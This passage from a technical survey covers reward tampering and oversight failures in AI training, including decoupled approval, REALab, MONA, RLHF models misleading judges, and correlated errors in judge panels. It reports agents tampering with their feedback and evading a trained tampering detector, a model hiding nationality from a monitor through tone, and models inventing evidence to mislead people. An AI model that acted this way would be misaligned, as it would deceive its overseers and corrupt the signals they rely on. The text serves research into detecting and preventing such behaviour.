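An ordinary agent always asks about the action it has just taken, so it sees only a reward of 1 for work and 10 for the button, and it learns to press the button. The decoupled agent sees averages of 6 for work and 5 for the button, which differ by the correct amount, 1. Suppose a single parameter controls the policy and raising it makes work more likely, so that the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for work and −0.5 for the button. The average update is then −2.25 for the ordinary agent and 0.25 for the decoupled one, and accurate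 feedback would also give 0.25. The decoupled agent's individual updates still range from −5 to 5.5, so the offset makes learning noisier.

If the button instead fixes every score at 10, the averages in the same table become 5.5 for working and 5 for the button. The update is still in the right direction, but it is half as large. An agent that pressed such a button 99% of the time would learn at 1% of the normal rate, so decoupling is much more useful if it begins while tampering is rare.

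A more serious problem is what Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandising action, which raises only the feedback about itself. If pressing the button adds 10 only when the agent asks about the button, the average feedback is 1 for working and 5 for the button, so the agent learns to press it. The extra feedback is proportional to the probability of pressing, so below 10% it averages less than 1 and working still has the higher average. They suspect that their guarantee could extend to such cases if these actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

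Independence at each step may also not be enough. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, a version of the method based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, learned to press the button. When the agent favoured the button, it both pressed it and asked about it more often, so over the whole of training, questions about the button tended to coincide with presses. They corrected this by making updates smaller for actions that the agent asks about often. The corrected version preferred working at least 80% of the time in 98% of runs, compared with 15% without the correction.

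### Experiments with feedback the agent can move

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a richer setting, a simulated three-dimensional world described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). This world has no protected reward channel. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

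The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10. For comparison, one agent received its rewards through a secure channel.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
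| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Agents trained on approval without decoupling mostly gathered apples, but picked up blocks they happened to pass. They had no reason to seek out blocks, because myopic training gives no credit for creating an opportunity to tamper later. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from the blocks.

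Most of the improvement in this table comes from myopic approval, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18% in the policy gradient agents. Decoupling accounts for the rest and raised the true return only slightly. On another task, where the simulated supervisor disapproved of tampering, agents trained on approval tampered in 1% of episodes even without decoupling. The clearest evidence for decoupling comes from 1,000 small, randomly generated environments with large offsets. The policy gradient agent with decoupling earned at least 80% of its supervisor's return in all of them, while the agent without it did so in 35%.

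The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples, and it caught every new case of tampering by an ordinary agent. When Uesato and colleagues made its output part of the reward, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without ending the episode. Detection that works on an existing policy can therefore fail once a policy trains against it.

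The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was accurate. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, which is harder than judging results. Each agent also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption of a uniform offset is too strong for many real settings and fails even in REALab.

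### Approval that does not wait for the outcome

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, applies myopic approval to language models without sampling a separate query. It rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, and training on that step ignores the rewards of later steps. The agent therefore gains nothing by using an early step to make a later reward easier to cheat.

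In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject each applicant. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the finances of an English applicant more harshly than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor rarely penalised it. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA stayed the same.

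In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, the observed reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far into the future each method optimized reward.

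Farquhar and colleagues then tried basing approval on results, an approach they relate to decoupled approval. They gave each rewritten loan application to a frozen model, let that model decide, and used the outcome as the approval for the rewrite. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed that sentiment. Separating the agent from its own later steps was not enough, because the approval still depended on another model that the agent's text could influence. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on what happens next.

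Because of this restriction, the agent won't learn a brilliant move if the overseer can't see why it is good and so doesn't approve of it. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test outputs instead of calculating them, or flattering a user in one chatbot reply.

The overseer's approval may also be hard to imitate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid world from the original study, where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to none and achieved the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With a learned approval model, Heath's best agent never hacked either, but it achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about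 a million in the original. An agent that seldom finishes the task has few chances to hack the reward, so the result is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

### When the response influences its judge

The labels behind a learned reward model look decoupled when annotators compare responses before training begins and on their own computers, as they usually do, because the policy can't change those labels later. Kumar and colleagues observe that an agent that learns only from data collected in advance has little or no opportunity to tamper. But they expect developers in practice to alternate between collecting data, training and deployment, which lets the policy influence the labels again. If annotators label the current policy's responses for the next reward model, a response that misleads them also corrupts that model's reward.

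A harder problem remains even without repeated rounds. The annotator has to read the response to judge it, and a confident tone, an invented quotation or a flattering remark in the response may influence that judgment. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about tasks in general, arguing that tampering is easier to avoid when an agent handles inanimate objects than when the task requires it to talk to its supervisor.

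In the notation of decoupled approval, the offset c(k) now depends on the query, so E[c(k) ∇log π(k)] no longer splits into two factors and doesn't vanish. Suppose an honest answer deserves a score of 1 and a persuasive wrong answer deserves 0, but reading the wrong answer makes the judge score it 2 points too high. The judge then gives 1 to the honest answer and 2 to the wrong one, whichever of them the policy sends to a user. Rarity doesn't help either, because a persuasive answer has its full effect whenever a judge reads it, while a button adds to the feedback only when the agent presses it.

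Majority voting has the same problem. Ten annotators in different places provide ten viewpoints, and if one is careless, the others will outvote them. But if all ten read the same invented quotation and can't check it, more than half may believe it. The locality assumption limits in advance how many viewpoints can be corrupt, but here the policy can learn to write responses that corrupt most of them.

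Decoupling is better suited to tampering with the grading process. A model that edits its scoring program also changes the scores of later responses, much as the button does. If training adjusted only the probabilities of responses sampled independently of the one that made the edit, the edit would bring no advantage unless it favoured responses that make similar edits. An edit that gave every response full marks would only slow learning.

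Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on influencing human judges, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method based on a learned reward model, and asked people to check the answers. For questions about a long story, 35 people had three minutes per answer. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The programming reward came from two simple tests that imitated the way people check programs. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training.

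| Task and training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly become more accurate. On the story questions, they had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students had spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so less effort doesn't explain the result.

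In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The reward model for the story questions never saw the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded plausible. The policy saw a version so shortened that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. When they fixed the faults in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

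Their criticism doesn't refute the underlying argument that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and Chandna and colleagues say explicitly that they don't dispute it. The faulty experiment shows only that a policy that couldn't find the right answer, trained by a judge that couldn't check the answer, became more convincing without becoming more accurate. The size of the effect in a sound training set-up is unknown.

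Automatic judges have the same weakness. The frozen model in the loan experiment changed its decisions in response to the tone of a summary, and a process reward model mentioned earlier gave full marks to a single sentence that promised to solve the problem. Grading with an answer key avoids this weakness because it checks only the final answer, not the argument for it. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on correctness itself, the policies became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

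## When several sources report the reward

A majority vote among viewpoints gives the true reward only if most of the viewpoints are sound. Designers who use several learned judges seldom know whether this is true, because each judge often makes mistakes and nobody knows which judgments are wrong. But if the judges err independently, the designers can work out each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, without knowing any of the right answers.

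These methods need to assume that the sources' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true answer, learning that one source is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. A source can be anything that reports on the same reward, such as a reward model, a verifier or a person.

### Accuracy without an answer key

Suppose several sources answer the same yes/no questions, such as whether a program is correct. Half the true answers are yes, and each source errs equally often on both kinds of question. For a source with accuracy a, let

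b = 2a − 1

so that b is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The agreement m between two sources is the share of questions on which they give the same answer minus the share on which they differ.

Sources 1 and 2 give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement is

m₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) − a₁(1 − a₂) − (1 − a₁)a₂ = b₁b₂

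Anyone can calculate the agreements from the answers alone. With three sources there are three agreements and three unknown accuracies, and b₂ and b₃ cancel in

b₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of b are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who sees only the answers would find these agreements:

| Sources | Same answer | Agreement m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
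| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

The formula gives b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so b₁ is 0.8 and source 1 has an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation recovers accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. With 1,000 questions, the estimate for source 1 would typically be off by two or three percentage points because of chance variation. Two sources would not be enough, because accuracies of 0.98 and 0.75 produce the same agreement of 0.48 as accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8.

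The accuracies also show how far to trust a particular verdict. When all three sources agree, they are right 98.8% of the time. When sources 2 and 3 outvote source 1, the majority is right only 51% of the time, because source 1 is much more accurate than either.

But accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreements as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because reversing the sign of every b leaves the products unchanged. This is the mirror world again, in which every source is wrong more often than right. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, after which someone swaps the meanings of the two labels. Unlabelled images can't reveal the swap. The usual solution is to assume that most sources do better than chance.

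Dawid and Skene introduced this kind of estimation in 1979. Their procedure guesses the answers, estimates each source's error rates from those guesses, uses the rates to improve the guesses, and repeats. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that this procedure can settle on a poor solution if the first guesses are bad. They start instead from the table of agreements between pairs of sources, which has a simple structure when the sources err independently. Their method also allows sources to err more often on one kind of question than the other. If the true answers aren't evenly split between yes and no, their method still ranks the sources but doesn't give their exact accuracies. Steinhardt and Liang also use the joint answers of three sources, which lets them recover how common each answer is and extend the method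 to questions with many possible answers.

### A fourth source as a test

Three accuracies can explain almost any three agreements, so three sources provide no check on the assumption of independence. A fourth source brings the number of agreements to six, while the number of unknown accuracies rises only to four. If the errors are independent, then

m₁₂ × m₃₄ = m₁₃ × m₂₄ = m₁₄ × m₂₃

because each product equals b₁b₂b₃b₄. Adding a source with an accuracy of 0.75 to the three in the example makes all three products 0.096.

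Suppose sources 3 and 4 are reward models built on the same language model, and both are wrong on 15% of questions instead of the 7.5% expected under independence. Their agreement rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the product m₁₂ × m₃₄ rises to 0.24 while the other two products stay at 0.096. This mismatch shows that some sources share errors, but not whether the pair is 3 and 4 or 1 and 2. Shared errors raise the estimated accuracy of the sources that share them and lower the estimate for the remaining source. Anyone who skipped the test and applied the formula to sources 1, 3 and 4 would estimate the accuracy of source 3 at 82% instead of 70%, and that of source 1 at 75% instead of 90%.

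Parisi and colleagues analyse a larger version of this problem, in which a group of sources, called a cartel, aims at some target other than the truth. A cartel changes the structure of the agreement table in a recognisable way, and Parisi and colleagues' weighted vote can withstand a small cartel.

A panel can still pass the test if all its members share errors, which in the terms of Parisi and colleagues makes the whole panel a cartel. Suppose that four judges really assess whether a response is convincing, and that their mistakes about this are independent. Suppose also that 75% of convincing responses are correct and 75% of unconvincing ones are wrong. The three products are then equal. A judge that is right 90% of the time about whether a response is convincing, whether or not it is, appears to be 90% accurate, but it is right only 70% of the time about whether the response is correct.

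Differences in question difficulty can have a similar effect even without bias. If four judges are always right on easy questions and right 60% of the time on hard ones, and half the questions are hard, their accuracy is 80%. The formula estimates it at 86%, and the test detects no problem. Steinhardt and Liang show that independence within finer categories, such as easy and hard questions, can be enough to estimate accuracy. However, the sources' answers must be detailed enough to distinguish those categories.

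### Disagreement and shared error

With reward models, developers often average several scores instead of counting votes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of such a panel into a part that makes the judges disagree and a part that survives in their average. After putting the judges on a common scale, they write judge j's score for a response as

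score = quality + constant for the prompt + error of judge j

The constant affects every response to a prompt equally, so it doesn't change which response wins. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, then

error variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, assuming that the prompt constants are the same for all judges. The two parts add up to σ². For four judges with σ² = 1, they are:

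| Error correlation | Error left in the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging four judges removes only 7.5% of the error variance of a single judge. The judges also agree closely, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would rarely go off. Low disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a score is reliable, since judges with independent errors would disagree ten times as much and their average would be far more accurate.

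More sophisticated analysis of the scores cannot recover the part of the error that judges share either. Afrin and Shihab take any function h of the response that averages zero for a given prompt, add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. If four judges each give a longer essay 7 and a shorter one 5, the longer essay may be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good, with every judge giving the longer one a point too many and the shorter one a point too few. The scores fit both explanations, however many judges take part.

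This is consistent with the earlier estimates of accuracy, which assumed there were no shared errors. Afrin and Shihab therefore say that finding shared errors requires either an outside measure of quality or an extra assumption about how the errors are structured.

Selecting responses by their scores makes the surviving error more harmful. If developers draw K responses and keep the one with the highest average score, and the errors in that average are normally distributed with variance v, the average overstates the quality of the chosen response by at most

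√(2v × ln K)

in expectation, apart from the constant for the prompt. With 32 responses and σ² = 1, the limit is 2.63 for a single judge and 1.32 for four independent judges. For four judges with a correlation of 0.9 it is 2.53, hardly better than for one.

### Measuring shared error with two anchors

An outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, usually has errors too. If developers treat the anchor as the truth, its errors look like errors shared by all the judges. For example, if the judges' average has a true error variance of 0.925 and the anchor has an error variance of 0.5, developers would estimate the shared error at 1.425.

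Their correction uses two anchors. Let e be the error in the judges' average, and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the anchors. Measured against the anchors, the average appears to have errors of e − η₁ and e − η₂. Multiplying these gives

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂

If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms average zero. Only the true error variance remains, which is 0.925 in the example.

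The correction can fail badly if the anchors share the judges' bias. With four judges and a correlation of 0.9, a component shared by all the judges accounts for 0.9 of the 0.925. If both anchors also contain that component, it cancels in both differences, and the estimate falls to 0.025. Using two more language models with the same preference for long answers as anchors would therefore make the panel look almost free of shared error.

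Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a learned judge. They compared how two learned anchors from different model families ranked responses, and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an exact verifier is least likely to be available.

### How independent are AI judges?

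Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent nine language models from seven families are, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models judged how statements relate to each other, such as whether one follows from or contradicts another, on three sets of 1,000 items. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. A fourth set of 1,000 items came from RewardBench.

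To summarise how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The number of effective votes from nine judges ranges from nine, if their errors are uncorrelated, down to one, if they always make the same mistakes. On the first set, MNLI, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give fewer than 2.6.

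| Data set | Effective votes, AI | Effective votes, people | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | – | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The human figures are for groups of ten, which Kohli simulated by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of 100. People appear to be about twice as independent as the models, but the comparison favours people because the majority of the same people defines the right answer. Any mistake that most of them share therefore counts as correct.

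On MNLI, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. When Kohli sorted items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed on them, difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap. With ten levels, it explained 13.5%.

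Choosing models from different companies did little to help. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

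Correlated errors also undermine the methods for estimating accuracy without an answer key. Dawid and Skene's procedure lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Even weighting the judges by their known accuracies improved on a simple majority by at most 0.2 percentage points on any of the four sets.

On a different task, a panel with a similar number of effective votes was much more useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check claims about products, such as whether a description supports the colour "silver". The 21 judges had about 2.6 effective votes. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges that shared a model and 0.34 between those that didn't. The panel matched the reference labels 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Three-judge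 panels averaged 91.8% with three different models and 89.9% with one model and three prompts.

When an expert audited 100 of the panel's unanimous verdicts, none was wrong. This differs from Kohli's 90.9% partly because the answer was usually plain from the product text. The audit also covered only cases where the panel agreed with the label that the data's generator had intended, so each verdict already had support from a source outside the panel. Finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

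What a panel adds therefore depends on the relative quality of its members as well as the number of effective votes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed every possible trio from 15 models. On a hard test, a trio's majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member, since two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

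Earlier work had found shared errors on a larger scale. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chen notes that the correlation rose with the models' accuracy and was higher for models from the same provider. Goel, Struber and colleagues also documented correlated failures across large model families in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). If correlation keeps rising with accuracy, better judges will make fewer mistakes but have a larger fraction of them in common.

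### What correlations between pairs leave out

Effective votes depend only on correlations between pairs of judges. Chen proves that, for three or more models, these correlations cannot determine how often all the models are wrong together. In the example below, three judges each get 200 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong, and the table shows two ways their errors could overlap.

| | Fully independent | Independent only in pairs |
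|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 480 |
| Exactly one wrong | 384 | 480 |
| Exactly two wrong | 96 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 40 |

In both columns, any two judges are wrong together on 40 questions, as independence predicts. Every pair therefore has zero correlation, and the formula gives three effective votes. Yet unanimous verdicts are right 98.5% of the time in one column and 92.3% in the other. The test based on products of agreements would not distinguish the two columns either, because it also compares judges only in pairs.

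Chen then measured joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The gap between the observed and predicted rates widened as Chen included more models, as we would expect if all models fail some problems for a common reason. With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

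Of 79 graduate-level science questions, Chen found essentially none that every model got wrong when choosing from a list of answers, but ten that every model got wrong when writing its own. A list gives each model a chance of guessing correctly, so multiple-choice tests can make a panel look safer than it will be on open-ended work.

Chen tested the models as solvers rather than judges. A judge without a reference answer often has to solve the problem itself, so a panel might approve a wrong response to a problem that none of the models can solve. The panel won't necessarily approve it, because the models can all be wrong without making the same mistake.

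### Modelling the shared error

Developers can try to estimate what the judges' errors have in common. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the response's quality and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers. It uses how the scores vary together to separate direct links between particular judges from influences shared by the whole panel. It then estimates which of those shared influences is quality and weights the judges accordingly.

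That last decision requires an assumption from outside the scores. By default, the version of CARE for continuous scores treats the strongest shared influence as quality. If all the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, it will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that length affects most. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default is doubtful.

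In tests with 11 to 20 small language models, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote, on the UltraFeedback dataset. Compared with a plain average of the scores on the same data, the reduction was about 9%. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, one version of CARE was right 69.5% of the time and another 54.3%, while a majority vote was right 62.6% of the time. Developers without labels might not know which version to use.

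CARE did better against some crude attacks. When a response consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority of the judges accepted it as correct 67.4% of the time, while CARE never did. For the single word "Solution", the acceptance rate was 55.8% by majority vote and 37.1% with CARE. Presumably the judges reacted differently enough to these strings for CARE to separate the strings' effect on the scores from the quality of the response. If the judges had all reacted the same way, as in Afrin and Shihab's proof, no method could have separated the two from the scores alone.

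### What ensembles of reward models achieve

Developers have used panels of reward models, called ensembles, mainly to limit reward hacking. In an influential early study, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the sample of text it learns from. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

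All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. The responses that a reward model scored highest also got lower scores from models from other pretraining runs than from models from the same run. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model again therefore produces a reward model that shares many of the original's errors.

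Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single reward models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained differently did best. Reward hacking still occurred because all the members shared some errors. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants gave formulaic answers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a result that explains this pattern. It considers reward models drawn independently from the same distribution, for example by repeating the training, and the policy that maximises their average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the ensemble grows, this policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the process could produce. The remaining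 difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of reward models, so going from 5 models to 500 reduces it by a factor of ten. If the training process tends to produce reward models that favour long answers, their average also favours long answers, and a larger ensemble only reproduces that preference more exactly.

The guarantee also weakens as the penalty shrinks, because its worst-case constant grows exponentially. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 7 at a penalty strength of 1 and nearly 5 billion at 0.1. Independent errors still average out in the long run, but the proof doesn't show that a few reward models are enough for aggressive training.

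Afrin and Shihab measured how much a small ensemble of judges improves on a single judge. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Choosing the answer with the highest average score solved 12 problems. Using only the judge that had done best on separate problems solved 9, a difference that could be due to chance. The average had a clearer advantage over the five judges taken individually. Its choices were correct 2.8 percentage points more often, and it overstated their quality by 0.107 less on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including CARE, was reliably better than the plain average.

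The five judges reduced score inflation but still missed most of the correct answers. The answer-writing model was very weak, with only 3% of its answers correct, so the gain may not be the same size for stronger models.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify a limit on the panel's error, using the two-anchor method with exact answers as one anchor. The certificate adds a safety margin to the estimated error variance to allow for the limited sample. With 80 pairs of answers, the margin was about 0.61, while the typical estimate was 0.017. The resulting limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

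### Sources that might fail differently

Judges' errors would be less correlated if designers could find sources whose mistakes have different causes. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would give nine judges about 3.5 effective votes. Evidence from Kohli's panel suggests that using different brands of language model isn't enough, while experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that different pretraining helps somewhat.

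Programs are a more promising addition to language-model judges. Unit tests accept a wrong program when none of them reaches the bug, while a language model may accept it because the code looks professional. These causes have little in common, although both sources could miss an unusual case that nobody thought of. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write 30 small programs that scored answers for properties such as structure, readability and relevance. Adding eight of them to the language-model judges made the combined scores more accurate, with an error 15.2% below that of a majority vote. However, they chose the eight using labelled data, so the improvement relied on some outside information.

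Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and language models would be more independent. People's errors come partly from haste and limited knowledge, which affect a model differently, but invented evidence can sway both. When Zhao and colleagues added a fake citation to responses, the average score from a panel of language models shifted by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. Adding a person or program that looks up the citation would help such a panel more than adding another reader who trusts it.

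Sources that err independently at first may stop doing so during training. Suppose that unit tests and a language-model judge each accept 10% of a policy's wrong programs, independently, so that 1% pass both. If training rewards only programs that pass both, the only wrong programs it reinforces are those in that 1%. They can become more common until both sources accept nearly all of the policy's wrong programs. Afrin and Shihab extend their limits on selection to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the assumed bounds given everything the search has already tried. They warn that this condition can fail when a policy trains against its judges.

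## When some rewards can be checked

A policy trained against several judges can still make errors that all of them miss. A few trusted checks of the true reward can reveal such errors. An expert might read a response line by line, or the check might happen in a safe state of a CRMDP, where the designers have tested the reward channel.

### What one check rules out

Suppose a verifier accepts four answers, A to D. Its verdicts are consistent with 16 ways of labeling them right or wrong. If an audit shows that A is wrong, eight remain. The earlier impossibility results relied on pairs of opposite labelings. The audit rules out one labeling in each pair, because opposite labelings differ on A.

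However, B is right in four of the remaining eight divisions and wrong in the other four, so the audit gives no information about B. A safe state has the same limitation. If the designers have tested the robot's sensor in the kitchen, the kitchen's reward is certain, but the shower's is as uncertain as before.

To learn about unchecked cases, an auditor needs a rule that connects them to the checked ones. The rule might be that errors persist, so a sensor that is faulty today will be faulty tomorrow. It might be that errors occur at a steady rate, so a random sample shows how common they are. Or it might be that similar answers tend to be wrong together, so one wrong answer casts doubt on others like it.

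### A single verified record

If errors persist, one check can settle every case. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models can use such a check. The test is a game with two options, exactly one of which earns a point, and a source that reports the result of each choice. For the first four rounds, the reports are accurate and the same option earns the point. After that, the options may swap values, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither.

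Suppose option M gives the higher reward at first, and later reports favour option W. Either the values have swapped or the reports are reversed. Both would produce the same history, so playing more rounds doesn't show which is true.

Nik Khah then adds one verified record, for example that the true reward in round 5 was 0, as the source had reported. Under the rules, a source that starts reversing its reports never stops, so one match shows that all the reports are accurate and that the values must have swapped. A mismatch would show that the reports are reversed.

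The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Each had to say whether the source was accurate or reversed by answering with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Nik Khah used 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Source | Values of the options | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
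|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Unchanged | 84.4% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| Accurate | Swapped | 75.8% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Reversed | Unchanged | 93.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Reversed | Swapped | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models identified reversed sources almost every time, but often misjudged accurate ones. When the reports had not flipped, Qwen 72B judged an accurate source to be reversed 38% of the time. It was always right about the same cases when the prompt stated the answer, so it had not misread the history. The record showing that the source was accurate even seems to have made this error more likely, since without any record the model judged the source to be reversed only 19% of the time. When the reports had flipped, it judged the source to be reversed 100% of the time without a record and 58% of the time with a record showing that the source was accurate.

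Irrelevant details affected these verdicts. The Qwen models correctly judged accurate sources 24 to 35 percentage points less often when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama did so 21 to 32 points less often when the later of the two answer letters stood for "accurate". Neither detail changed the results for reversed sources by more than 3.5 points.

False positives matter most when faults are rare. If 5% of sources were reversed and a model flagged all of them, but also flagged 38% of the accurate ones, only about 12% of the flagged sources would be reversed.

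The models also made little use of their correct diagnoses. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked them which of two new options gave a reward. They could work this out by reversing the source's reports. In games where they had recognised that the reports were reversed, the Qwen models chose the right option at most 20% of the time, and Llama less than half the time.

The 38% is the most reliable of the high error rates. Nik Khah had set minimum standards in advance, such as 90% accuracy when the prompt states the answer. Applying them to each situation separately excludes the 58% and both of Llama's figures for accurate sources. All three models date from 2024, and a model that could write out the comparison might do much better. The comparison only involves checking whether two numbers match, so designers could also leave it to a simple program.

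### How many random audits are enough

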